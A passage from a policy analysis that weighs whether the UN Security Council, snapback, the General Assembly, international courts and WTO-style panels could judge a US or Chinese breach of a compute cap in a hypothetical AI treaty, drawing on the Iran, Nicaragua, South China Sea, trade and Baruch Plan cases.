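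The United States said the laboratories belonged to a programme that helped former Soviet republics secure dangerous pathogens and detect disease outbreaks. It called the complaint disinformation and said it had already answered the allegations in Geneva. Russia said its questions remained open and that Western governments were afraid of an investigation. A UN disarmament official had told the Council the week before that the UN knew of no such weapons programme and lacked both the mandate and the technical capacity to investigate one.

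The draft received two votes and needed nine, so it would have failed without a Western veto, even if the three Western members had not voted. An investigation is ordinarily a Chapter VI matter, and on a strict reading both the accuser and the accused should have abstained. Both voted, but if they had abstained, only China would have supported the draft.

The ten abstentions are the more useful evidence for an AI agreement. The elected members had a long file compiled by the accuser, a denial by the accused and no neutral body able to determine who was right. The commission would not have helped much, since Russia and the United States would both have sat on it. An inspectorate with meters in the data centre would give such members better evidence. The accuser might well then collect nine votes, in which case the veto, which made no difference in 2022, would decide the outcome.

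### Snapback, a veto for the accuser

Diplomats found one way to make the veto help restore sanctions instead of blocking them. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in a deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union. The Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231 and lifted the sanctions it had imposed from 2006 onwards. The Western governments wanted to be sure they could restore those sanctions if Iran cheated, and they expected Russia or China to veto any new ones. The negotiators therefore agreed on a rule known as snapback.

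1. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes to be "significant non-performance" of the commitments.
2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member has proposed one after ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. If the Council adopts that resolution, nothing changes. If it does not, the old sanctions apply again when the 30 days are over.

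The sanctions return unless the Council acts to stop them, so a permanent member that wants them back can veto the resolution in step 2. A permanent member friendly to Iran cannot use its veto to keep them from returning. No one has to prove the violation, because the rule requires only that the notifying state believe it occurred.

The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, two years after President Trump had left the Iran nuclear deal. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members replied that a country that had left the deal was no longer a participant, and successive Council presidents declined to act on the US notification. The United States announced that the sanctions were back in force, but almost all other countries continued to treat them as lifted.

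Britain, France and Germany were still participants when they notified the Council on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the rule was due to expire. On 19 September a draft resolution to continue the sanctions relief failed. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. A week later, Russia and China proposed extending the relief, and only Algeria and Pakistan voted with them. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* gives the same count. Neither draft came near the nine votes it needed, so the Western permanent members did not have to use their vetoes. On 27 September the UN Secretariat treated the sanctions as restored.

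### Why Russia and China deny that it happened

After the second vote, Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyansky, told the Council that "there has been no snapback and there will be no ..." (RFE/RL, 2025). Russia and China have since offered three main arguments.

Russia objected before the first vote that the three European countries were themselves "chronic violators" of the deal and had no standing to invoke it. This is the most serious of the arguments, because a party that has broken a bargain is in a poor position to claim its benefits, and in 2023 the Europeans kept some sanctions on Iran that the deal required them to lift. They replied that Iran had broken its commitments years earlier. Resolution 2231 contains no procedure for settling which side is right, and it gives any participant the right of notification without requiring that the participant itself has complied.

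Iran International's *Russia, China reject Iran sanctions at Security Council showdown* reports that China's deputy ambassador, Sun Lei, said in December 2025 that the Council had never reached a consensus on whether the Europeans could trigger snapback. That is true, but the snapback rule did not require a consensus, because it was designed for a Council that could not agree.

The remaining argument is that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that nobody has a mandate to report on Iran any longer. Iran's ambassador, Amir-Saeid Iravani, made this argument at the same meeting, according to Global Issues' *Security Council remains divided over Iran nuclear programme, sanctions stay in place* (2025). Russia and China agree. But if snapback worked, the sanctions had returned three weeks before the expiry date, so the argument works only for someone who already believes that snapback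 had failed.

The Western case seems stronger on the text, but that has been of limited use. To administer the restored sanctions, the Council needs a sanctions committee, the 1737 Committee (created by Resolution 1737 in 2006), and a panel of experts to investigate violations. Sanctions committees work by consensus, so any member can hold up an appointment without casting a public veto. Massoud (2026), in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, reported almost a year after snapback that the committee had neither a chair nor a panel. Behnam Ben Taleblu, an Iran specialist at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, had told RFE/RL in September 2025 that he would judge snapback by whether Western governments recreated the panel. By that test snapback has failed so far, though the sanctions still give governments that want to apply them a legal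 basis.

### The Iran file after the 2026 referral

Before the IAEA Board reported Iran in September 2026, Council members were already arguing about whether they could discuss Iran at all. On 9 June, Russia demanded a vote on the agenda. Its representative accused other members of flagrantly violating the Council's earlier decisions, according to the UN Transcripts' record of the session, *Non-proliferation* (2026). China added that the Council had concluded its consideration of the Iranian nuclear issue. The members adopted the agenda by 11 votes to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. They voted on the agenda again on 10 July, with the same result.

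In the June debate, the American representative complained that two members were preventing the 1737 Committee from delivering the report it owes the Council every 90 days. To get around this, Liberia's representative proposed that the Council could ask the Secretary-General to have his own staff report on Iran for the time being, open a channel between the parties and set a deadline for negotiations. His proposal could also be useful for an AI agreement, since officials who only compile facts don't need a sanctions committee to supervise them. But they would still need the facts, and inspectors had no access to the bombed sites in Iran.

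The IAEA Board referred Iran to the Security Council on 9 September. The next day, China and Russia again rejected the sanctions committee's legitimacy (Kossaify, 2026, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*), and the US envoy said Washington would consult its partners about ways to strengthen the sanctions.

On 17 September, the United States put to a vote a draft resolution that would have extended the panel of experts' mandate, due to expire on 26 September, by a year. Russia again objected to the agenda at the start of the session. The draft received 11 votes in favour but failed because Russia and China voted against it. Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The Council had split the same way in June and July, but the majority won then because the votes were procedural and the veto did not apply.

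Russia and China vetoed a US proposal to extend a panel of UN experts that had never had any members. Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed names, but the appointments never went through, according to Gulf News' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026). Jennifer Locetta, the American deputy ambassador, said the experts would have exposed prohibited cooperation between Iran and its partners. On her account, Russia and China were protecting themselves as much as Iran. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, replied that snapback had been illegal, so there was no panel to extend, and that Washington had chosen confrontation by insisting on a vote.

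Afterwards the United States said it would stop trying to establish the panel through the committee and would focus on getting a chair appointed and updating the list of sanctions targets, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. France said it would study other means of enforcement. One possibility is a monitoring team run outside the UN by a group of governments, like the one that replaced the North Korea experts after a Russian veto in 2024.

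The Council took up the referral on 27 October. Russia disputed the legality of the meeting, according to *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026) from Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director-general, asked Iran to give his inspectors information and access "without any further delay", a request he had been making in Vienna for more than a year. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) described the referral as largely symbolic, given the Russian and Chinese vetoes. Both countries had supported the 2006 referral, and sanctions followed.

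Iran has no veto, so it depends on the goodwill of two countries that do. If China or the United States were accused of exceeding the compute cap, it could use its own veto.

### Could the United States and China use snapback on each other?

A snapback clause in an AI agreement would be appealing because either country could accuse the other and use its veto to ensure that the penalty took effect. The accused country could not use its own veto to stop the penalty.

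Snapback first requires sanctions to restore, and the Council has none against the United States or China. When it lifted its sanctions on Iran in 2015, it had six earlier resolutions that it could bring back. To create a similar mechanism, the United States and China would have to vote for sanctions on themselves, suspend them immediately and give each other the power to activate them. Russia and China accepted snapback in 2015 because it was aimed at a third country, and nothing in either government's record suggests that it would accept the same arrangement against itself.

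If the agreement included a snapback clause, sanctions could return without anyone first judging the facts. The great powers could tolerate that when Iran was the only possible target, but in the invented case the facts are in dispute. The United States could restore sanctions on China while refusing to show its intelligence, and China could respond a day later with a notification about Texas, whether or not it believed the accusation. Knowing this, each side would probably use the clause only when it was ready to lose the whole agreement. If the clause deterred any violations, they would be large ones, and it would do little about doubtful ones. The drafters could require a finding by the inspectorate's board before anyone could send a notification. That would restore some judgment to the process, but it would also bring back the delays and abstentions that come with a board.

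Snapback would also be too slow to stop a training run, since three runs like the one in the invented case could finish within its 30-day period.

Sanctions also depend on governments to carry them out. After September 2025, Russia and China denied that the sanctions on Iran existed, and they had the power to keep the committee and the panel from functioning. China would surely say the same about sanctions on itself, as would the United States, which has far more influence over the world's banks than Iran ever had. Many governments would side with whichever country they traded with more.

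Both countries have measures that they could lift and restore without the Council. The United States could relax its export controls on AI chips as part of an agreement and make each year's licences depend on China's compliance. China could do the same with its export restrictions on rare earths, the metals that electronics makers need for magnets and other parts. Each benefit would lapse unless the country granting it renewed it, which would keep the useful part of snapback without requiring a Council vote. It would also leave each government to judge the other's compliance.

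### The General Assembly

Each of the 193 UN members has one vote in the General Assembly, and none has a veto. Since April 2022, the Assembly's president has had to convene a debate within ten working days of any veto in the Security Council. Liechtenstein led the campaign for this rule, which diplomats call the veto initiative.

The Assembly debated the Iran veto on 1 October 2026, ten weekdays after the vote. Sun Lei said China had acted to "uphold a correct sense of right and wrong". He blamed the deadlock on the American withdrawal from the 2015 deal and on two rounds of strikes on Iran during negotiations. The European Union's delegate replied that no UN member should prevent the Council from functioning. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports that the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, told delegates that the initiative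 could not substitute for Council action, then sent the Council a summary.

In his speech, Sun defended the veto without discussing what the experts might have found, which shows how little a permanent member has to disclose in such a debate. In the invented case, China or the United States could likewise speak at length about the other's hostility without mentioning the training records. The rule has some value for smaller states, which get an explanation on the public record and a chance to answer it. But it applies only when a member has cast a veto. It doesn't require a debate when a draft fails to get nine votes, as Russia's did in 2022, or when sponsors withdraw a draft because they expect a veto.

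An older procedure, Uniting for Peace, goes further. The Assembly adopted it by resolution in November 1950, during the Korean War. If disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from dealing with an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression, the Assembly can take up the matter and recommend collective measures. Any nine Council members or a majority of UN members can call an emergency special session, and the accused cannot veto the Council's vote to call one because that vote is procedural. Important resolutions need two-thirds of the votes cast, and abstentions do not count.

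Article 12 of the Charter bars the General Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute while the Security Council is exercising its functions on it, unless the Council asks. The Assembly has read this loosely for decades, and the International Court of Justice noted in 2004 that the two bodies increasingly deal with the same matter in parallel. China or the United States might still raise Article 12, but a veto would weaken the claim that the Council was exercising its functions.

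China was an early target of Uniting for Peace. In November 1950 the Soviet Union vetoed a draft resolution that called on Chinese forces to leave Korea, and the General Assembly then took up the matter. In February 1951 it found that the People's Republic, which did not yet hold China's seat at the UN, had engaged in aggression. In May it recommended an embargo on arms, petroleum and materials useful for making weapons. The embargo was not binding, but the United States and its allies applied it, as they were largely doing already.

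Two later cases involved permanent members that did have seats. In 1956 Britain and France vetoed drafts on their attack on Egypt, and the Assembly called for a ceasefire and a withdrawal. Both countries withdrew within weeks, mainly because Britain was running out of reserves and the United States refused to support the pound. In March 2022 the Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine, but Russia kept its forces there.

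The General Assembly's calls for withdrawal worked over Suez in 1956 but not over Ukraine in 2022, because only in 1956 did a country on which the accused depended put economic pressure on them. In a dispute over the Chinese data centre, the Assembly could recommend that states stop selling AI chips to China, and the states that make the best chips already restrict those sales under American pressure. If the dispute were over the Texas site, a recommendation against the United States would have to persuade governments that rely on it for defence and for much of their computing. The Assembly has called on Washington to end its embargo on Cuba almost every year since 1992, usually by large majorities, and the embargo is still in place.

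## Whether courts and trade panels can judge the United States and China

An international court could decide whether a Chinese data centre exceeded the compute cap without a Security Council vote, but only with China's consent. International courts have jurisdiction only over states that have accepted it, and a state can attach conditions to its acceptance or later withdraw it. The United States and China have done both.

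### Consent to the World Court

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) is the UN's main judicial body. Its fifteen judges decide disputes between states, and their judgments bind the parties and cannot be appealed. States can agree to send the Court a single dispute, or sign a treaty with a clause that lets any party sue another before the Court over that treaty. A state can also file a declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction in disputes with any other state that has filed one.

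The United States filed a declaration in August 1946 and withdrew it in 1985. China's Nationalist government also filed one in 1946. In 1972, soon after taking over China's UN seat, the People's Republic announced that it did not recognise that declaration, and it has never filed its own. Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council with a declaration in force.

Both countries are also wary of treaty clauses that let parties sue one another at the Court. China rejected the one in the Genocide Convention when it ratified, and the United States made any case against it under that clause depend on its specific consent. The United States has been more willing to go to the Court as a claimant than as a defendant. It sued Iran in 1979 over the hostages in its Tehran embassy and won, relying partly on a protocol to the treaty on diplomatic relations. It left that protocol in 2018,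 after the Palestinians used it to sue over the American embassy's move to Jerusalem. It had left a similar protocol on consular relations in 2005, after Mexico used it to win a case about Mexican citizens on American death rows.

In 2004, in a case brought by Mexico, the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to review the convictions of 51 Mexicans whom the police had not told of their right to contact a consulate. President Bush instructed state courts to comply, but Texas refused, and the US Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that the judgment was not enforceable in American courts unless Congress made it so. Texas executed José Medellín, one of the 51, that August. In the Texas version of the invented dispute, the company could make the same argument if an international court ordered the United States to have the company's model deleted. To prevent that,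 Congress would have to pass a law making such rulings enforceable in American courts when the agreement took effect.

### Nicaragua v. United States

In the early 1980s the United States armed and trained the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government, and in early 1984 the CIA mined Nicaraguan harbours. Expecting Nicaragua to sue at the International Court of Justice, Secretary of State George Shultz notified the UN on 6 April 1984 that the American declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction no longer covered disputes with Central American states, with immediate effect. Nicaragua sued three days later. But the declaration promised six months' notice before termination, and the Court held the United States to it.

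After the Court ruled in November 1984 that it had jurisdiction, the United States stopped taking part in the case. One of its reasons was that much of its evidence against Nicaragua came from sensitive intelligence, which it would not put before a court with two judges from Warsaw Pact countries.

The case continued without the United States, and the Court gave judgment on 27 June 1986, according to the ICJ's press notice, *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). According to the ICJ's summary, the judges first voted, by eleven to four, to apply a reservation in the 1946 declaration that limited cases under multilateral treaties. This prevented them from applying the UN Charter, so they relied mainly on customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind all states. Under those rules they found, by twelve votes to three, that the United States had unlawfully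 used force against Nicaragua and owed it reparations.

If the losing state ignores a judgment of the Court, the winner may go to the Security Council, as Nicaragua did. On 28 October 1986, eleven members voted for a draft resolution calling for full and immediate compliance, three abstained, and the United States vetoed it. A week later the General Assembly called for compliance by 94 votes to 3. By then Congress had approved $100 million for the contras. The United States never paid reparations, and in 1991 a new Nicaraguan government on better terms with Washington dropped the claim.

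The judgment influenced the law more than the war. Courts and governments still use it to distinguish an armed attack, which entitles the victim to defend itself by force, from less serious uses of force. It also set a test for when a state is responsible for what a private group does. The Court held the United States responsible for the mining and for supporting the contras, but not for the contras' own abuses, because the evidence did not show that the United States had "effective control" over those operations.

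That test would help whichever government was accused in the hypothetical case. The United States could say that a private company planned and ran the training in Texas, and China could say the same of its operator. The agreement would need a rule making each government responsible for every large data centre on its territory, whoever owns it.

### The South China Sea award

China has accepted compulsory adjudication in one area outside trade where it has important security interests. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which it ratified in 1996, lets one party take another to arbitration over many kinds of dispute without asking for consent again. Parties may exclude certain subjects, and in 2006 China excluded maritime boundaries, historic title and military activities.

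The Philippines began a case in January 2013 and worded it to avoid the exclusions. The Philippines asked whether the convention allowed China's claim to historic rights within its "nine-dash line", which encloses most of the South China Sea, and what rights to the surrounding waters came with owning various reefs and rocks. It did not ask who owned any island or where a boundary should run. China refused to take part. Under the convention's rules, the president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea then appointed the missing arbitrators, and the case could go ahead as long as the panel was satisfied that it had jurisdiction and that the claims were well founded.

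The arbitrators ruled on 12 July 2016 that China's claim to historic rights had no legal basis where it went beyond the convention. They also found that China had violated Philippine rights and severely damaged coral reefs. They declined to judge a standoff between Chinese and Philippine vessels at Second Thomas Shoal because it involved military activities. China declared the award null and void and kept its bases on the reefs.

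The award has still been useful to other governments. Indonesia cited it in 2020 when rejecting Chinese claims near its Natuna islands, the United States adopted its main findings as policy that year, and the Philippines relied on it in a 2024 law on its maritime zones. The award has changed little at sea. Chinese coastguards let Filipino fishermen return to Scarborough Shoal in late 2016, but only after President Rodrigo Duterte had set the award aside and sought better relations with Beijing. The United States regularly urges China to comply, but it has never ratified the convention, so other states cannot sue it under that treaty.

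An AI agreement could copy the rule that a party cannot stop a case by staying away, and it could give the arbitrators a question as narrow as those in the Philippine case, such as whether a single training run exceeded 10^24 FLOP. An exclusion for military activities would be much more dangerous in an AI agreement than it is at sea, because a government could quickly assign a data centre to its defence ministry, whereas it can't easily pass off a fishing dispute as a naval operation.

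### Trade disputes between the two countries

The United States and China let outsiders judge them over trade. Every member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) accepts adjudication when it joins. The United States was a founding member in 1995, and China joined in 2001. *Litigating Rivalry* (Comerma, 2026) counts 23 WTO complaints by the United States against China and 18 by China against the United States up to 12 September 2025.

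A complaint starts with talks. If those fail, the complainant asks for a panel, usually of three trade experts. The accused can block the first request but not a second. On 24 November 2026, for example, the United States refused Brazil's first request for a panel on new American duties (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026), but Brazil can ask again.

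The panel's report becomes binding when the WTO's members adopt it, which happens automatically unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. Diplomats call this "negative consensus", as does the Office of the US Trade Representative in *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026). Before 1995, under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), adoption needed everyone's agreement, so the loser could block a ruling against itself. The reversal removed that veto, much as snapback did for the sanctions on Iran.

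The WTO cannot fine anyone, and it leaves enforcement to the country that wins the dispute. If the loser does not comply, the winner may ask for permission to retaliate by raising tariffs on the loser's goods or suspending other obligations to it. The retaliation must be equivalent to the trade the winner loses because of the violation, and arbitrators set the amount if the two sides disagree. Washington relied on this limit in USTR's *Integrated Executive Summary of the United States of America* (2019).

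The United States and China have both obeyed trade rulings that hurt their interests. In December 2003 President Bush lifted tariffs on imported steel after losing a case to China, the European Union and six other complainants. The EU was days away from retaliating. In 2014 the United States, the EU and Japan won a case against China's export restrictions on rare earths, and China removed its quotas in January 2015. Both governments complied by cancelling a rule, which a government can do quickly and at a cost it can estimate.

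Comerma counts just under half of all complaints against either country as resolved, but that category includes cases the parties settled or withdrew, so the figure does not measure compliance with rulings.

### China's two retaliation awards

China has twice won the right to ask for retaliation against the United States. Both cases concerned American duties on Chinese goods that the US government considered unfairly cheap or subsidised.

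| Case | Complaint | Award | Annual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS471, anti-dumping methods | 2013 | 1 November 2019 | $3,579.128 million |
| DS437, anti-subsidy duties | 2012 | 26 January 2022 | $645.121 million |

The larger award was the third highest in the WTO's history and about half of what China had wanted, according to International Business Times' *China Trade War Update*. Raja (2019), in *China can seek retaliation against US up to $3.6 billion annually*, explains that it followed from the United States' failure to comply with an earlier ruling. The award equalled roughly 3 per cent of the goods that the United States sold to China that year. In the other case, China finally asked for 788.75 million dollars a year, while the United States said the figure should be no more than 106 million, Third World Network reports. The arbitrators used a type of economic model of trade flows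 that both sides had accepted. An American spokesman called the result "deeply disappointing", VOA reported.

China has announced no tariffs under either award. An award only sets a ceiling, and the winner must ask WTO members for authorisation, which China does not appear to have done. It had little reason to ask, because since 2018 it had been putting tariffs on far more American trade without permission, and in January 2020 the two governments signed a trade agreement that kept its disputes away from outside judges. *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles*, a WTO summary reposted by the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, shows that the United States was still filing progress reports on the 2013 case in February 2026.

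### Appeals to an empty court

A party that loses before a WTO panel can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has seats for seven judges. Successive American administrations have blocked appointments to fill its vacancies, and since 11 December 2019 it has had too few judges to hear new appeals. The EU told other members that since that date the WTO has no longer guaranteed a binding decision (EEAS, *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting*, 2026).

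World Trade Organization (WTO) members cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending, and appeals now stay pending indefinitely because the WTO's Appellate Body has no judges. The losing country can therefore block a ruling by appealing, as both the United States and China have done. This restores the veto that losing countries had before 1995.

| Panel report | Loser | What the panel ruled against | Appeal |
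|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | United States | Extra duties on Chinese goods | October 2020 |
| December 2022 | United States | Steel and aluminium duties | January 2023 |
| December 2022 | United States | "China" labels on goods from Hong Kong | January 2023 |
| August 2023 | China | Duties in retaliation for the steel and aluminium duties | September 2023 |
| January 2026 | United States | Tax credits for clean energy | February 2026 |

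The first ruling covered duties on about $250 billion worth of goods, according to Space War's *WTO faults US over Trump's China tariffs* (2020), an AFP report. The law firm Thompson Hine described the 2023 ruling against China as a landmark, but China appealed a month later, which kept it from taking effect. By then China had joined a group of members, led by the EU, that use arbitration in place of the unavailable WTO appeals. The United States has not joined, so the arrangement does not cover disputes between the two countries.

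In the tax credit case, the panel rejected the United States' defence that it was protecting public morals, including norms against unfair competition. USTR (2026) called part of the report "absurd" and said that it ignored the harm done by China's industrial policies. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Washington appealed to the Appellate Body and, for the 95th time, blocked a proposal to appoint judges to it (Kanth, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, 2026). By 24 November the proposal had 132 sponsors and had failed 102 times.

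Washington's legal argument is that the Appellate Body invented rights and obligations that WTO members never negotiated. In October 2026 it told the other members that it had found 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. USTR argued in July 2025 that limits on what WTO judges may do are vital to American sovereignty because they prevent the country from being bound by rules that Congress has not approved. A court for AI would face the same objection as soon as it had to interpret an unclear term, such as what counts as one training run.

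Alan Sykes, a trade law scholar, argues in Freedom Frequency's *Lessons for Designing a Better Trading System* that the older GATT now looks more robust than the WTO because it settled disputes through flexibility and diplomacy. Great powers may stay longer in a system that lets them refuse a ruling. But they refuse rulings in the cases they care about most, which would surely include a breach of a compute cap.

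Governments still find panels worth using. *2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019* (2026) notes that six of the 2025 complaints concerned the Trump administration's tariffs. In October 2026, WTO members discussed making panel reports final, which would end appeals of this kind.

### The security exception

Trade law also has a national security exception, which both governments would probably want to copy into an AI agreement. Article XXI of the GATT allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances. The two relevant here are trade in arms, or in other goods meant directly or indirectly to supply a military establishment, and a "war or other emergency in international relations".

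For seventy years governments mostly avoided testing the security exception. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained about American export controls and objected that practically anything could count as war potential. The other members rejected the complaint. A panel first interpreted Article XXI in 2019, in a case about Russian limits on Ukrainian goods in transit. Russia said the panel had no right to review its security decisions. According to *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe, 2026), the United States largely agreed. China wanted review, but with "extreme caution" and respect for each member's discretion over its own security.

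The panel took a middle course. A member may decide for itself what its essential security interests are and what it must do to protect them, provided that it acts in good faith and that its actions are plausibly linked to those interests. The panel decides whether the required circumstances, such as an emergency, exist. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency, and the panel considered it irrelevant who had caused the conflict.

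The United States lost disputes over steel and the Hong Kong labels under the same test in December 2022. In the labels case it pointed to China's suppression of rights in Hong Kong, but the panel required "a breakdown or near-breakdown" in relations and did not find one. Trade Law Daily (2024) described that dispute as in limbo almost two years later. The United States still maintains that only it can judge its own security, and neither ruling binds it because both are under appeal.

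### China's complaint about chip export controls

The most relevant WTO case for AI is DS615, which China opened on 12 December 2022 against American controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them. China argued that the controls discriminate against it and amount to an export ban, and that Washington was using security as a pretext for keeping its technological lead. *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs* reports that the United States replied that the WTO was "not the appropriate forum". When Taiwan asked to join the talks, the American ambassador, Pagán (2023), agreed but wrote that national security issues are "not susceptible to review or capable of resolution" at the WTO.

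Jaffe considers the merits a surprisingly close call. He expects the United States to have little trouble showing a security interest and a plausible link to it, but more trouble proving an emergency. To meet the 2022 standard, it would have to argue that relations with China are near breakdown, an odd claim in a year when the two presidents met repeatedly. He thinks it would do better with the clause on goods that supply a military establishment, since the Chinese armed forces have reportedly obtained Nvidia chips despite the controls. No panel has ruled on how that clause applies to ordinary commercial chips.

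China amended the complaint repeatedly, most recently in January 2025, but as of April 2026 the case had not gone before a panel. The United States could not have blocked a panel, since a second request for one succeeds automatically. China may have seen little point in winning a report that Washington would appeal, leaving the dispute unresolved. A loss would have meant a ruling that the US controls were lawful, and a win could have set a precedent against China's own export controls on rare earths. In June 2026 China's commerce ministry was still protesting at a press briefing that the United States "abused export controls in the name of national security", according to *China says US abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026).

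### A panel for the compute cap

Suppose the AI agreement sets up a WTO-style panel whose rulings are adopted automatically and cannot be appealed. The United States accuses the Chinese data centre, and the panel has to decide whether the centre trained one model or three.

The panel's first difficulty is evidence. The Americans won't hand over all their intelligence, and China has the training records. The ICJ faced a similar problem in 1949, in Britain's case against Albania over mines that had damaged two British warships. Only Albania could know who had laid them, so the Court allowed Britain to rely on circumstantial evidence, as long as it left no room for reasonable doubt. Britain withheld some naval orders as secret, and the Court did not hold that against it. By that standard, the power meter readings alone would not prove that China broke the agreement, because three lawful runs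 would produce the same readings. The panel would need either the records or a rule that a party loses if it refuses to produce them. In the Texas version, the same rule would force the US government to choose between losing the case and making a company open its files.

Time is less of an obstacle than the trade cases suggest. The tax credit case took 22 months from complaint to report, and China waited nearly ten years for the smaller of its two awards. But those panels had to examine whole bodies of law, while a compute panel would have to answer only one factual question. Courts can also issue orders before they decide a case. The ICJ issued its first order against the United States 31 days after Nicaragua sued, telling it to stop mining Nicaraguan ports. A compute panel with similar powers could order the operator to keep its logs and not to copy or release the model. The order would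 come after the nine-day run, but it might still keep the model from spreading if the accused obeyed it.

WTO remedies are harder to transfer to an AI agreement. WTO arbitrators can estimate the value of lost exports, even when the two sides' initial figures differ by hundreds of millions of dollars. Nobody can calculate the tariff equivalent to a model trained with three times the permitted compute, because the other side fears a military advantage or an accident. A government that valued the model more than the tariff cost it would also accept the tariff and keep the model. WTO remedies generally require a country to withdraw an offending measure but do not compensate for past harm, so an operator that had finished training could claim to be in compliance already. The panel would need the power to order the model's deletion, and inspectors would have to check that no copy remained.

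Even a panel with those powers would depend on both governments accepting review of a security claim. The United States has refused such review over steel, where the military stakes were modest. China defends review when American measures are challenged, but it excluded military activities from arbitration at sea and refused to appear even in a case designed to avoid them. If the agreement contained an exception like Article XXI, China could say that its data centre was doing defence work, and the United States could say the same of the one in Texas. A panel following the 2019 ruling would ask whether the claim was plausible, and for a large AI model it nearly always would be. The negotiators could leave the exception out, but then each government would have to agree in advance to let foreigners decide a question about its most sensitive computers and to give them enough of the records to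 decide it.

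## Who would decide on a violation under the drafted AI treaties

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed an international agreement on atomic technology, the most sensitive it had. Other governments would judge violations, and no country could veto the punishment. The proposal failed, but the people now drafting AI treaties face the same choice between giving a body the authority to convict a great power and persuading that country to join.

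### The Baruch Plan

The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. An international authority would own or manage all atomic work that could lead to a bomb, and would license and inspect the rest. Once the system worked, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. Governments would agree in advance on penalties for five offences, including possessing a bomb, seizing one of the authority's plants and interfering with its work.

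Baruch wanted these penalties exempted from the Security Council veto. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he told the commission, according to the text of his speech in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). His main reason was that debate could take too long. A government that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb in twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

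*The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, explains that Baruch added the penalties himself. Two groups, one led by the diplomat Dean Acheson and the other by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, had designed the technical part of the plan as a warning system. If a government threw out the international authority's staff and seized a plant, other countries would have about a year to respond, by war if necessary. Both groups opposed Baruch's penalties, apparently because they thought them politically unworkable, and argued that nobody could have absolute security. Baruch replied that the warning might be as short as three months, and President Truman sided with him.

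This reversed American policy. A year earlier, American negotiators had wanted a veto in the Charter because the administration would not let the UN order American troops into action without American consent. They now argued that the exception covered only atomic energy and that states would accept it freely by signing.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered Baruch on 19 June 1946. A telegram from Walter Bedell Smith, the US ambassador in Moscow, quotes his counter-proposal for an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. In July Gromyko said that it would be "wrong, and perhaps fatal" to undermine the unanimity of the permanent members. He had a practical reason as well as a principled one to defend the veto, since most UN members then voted with Washington and a system without vetoes would have exposed the Soviet Union to punishment far more than the United States.

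The Soviet Union made one concession in 1947, when it proposed that the control body could decide on inspections by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Bernhard Bechhoefer, a historian of the talks whom Wu cites, thought this could have moved the argument from the Security Council's veto to the less sensitive question of what the control body might do. The Americans never found out which cases the Soviet Union considered appropriate, because they held to their original position.

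The commission endorsed the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council did not act on it. In May 1948 the commission admitted it had reached a stalemate. The talks stopped in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

The two countries disagreed about more than the veto. The United States wanted to keep its bombs until the controls worked, while the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first and distrusted foreign inspectors. Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or desirable, according to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents. Bechhoefer complained that Baruch's stand let Moscow reject the plan over the veto without having to defend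 its position on inspection.

Baruch may also have given up a lot for something of little use. He knew that the ultimate penalty was war, and a majority vote in New York would not have made a war against the Soviet Union any easier to fight. Acheson and Lilienthal's warning system required no vote, but it relied on having about a year to respond. The training run in the invented case lasts nine days, which leaves much less time.

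### Two drafts from 2025

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California argues that AI much more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction. People associated with it have published two draft treaties to prevent anyone from building such AI. The drafts differ greatly on who would decide whether a violation has occurred.

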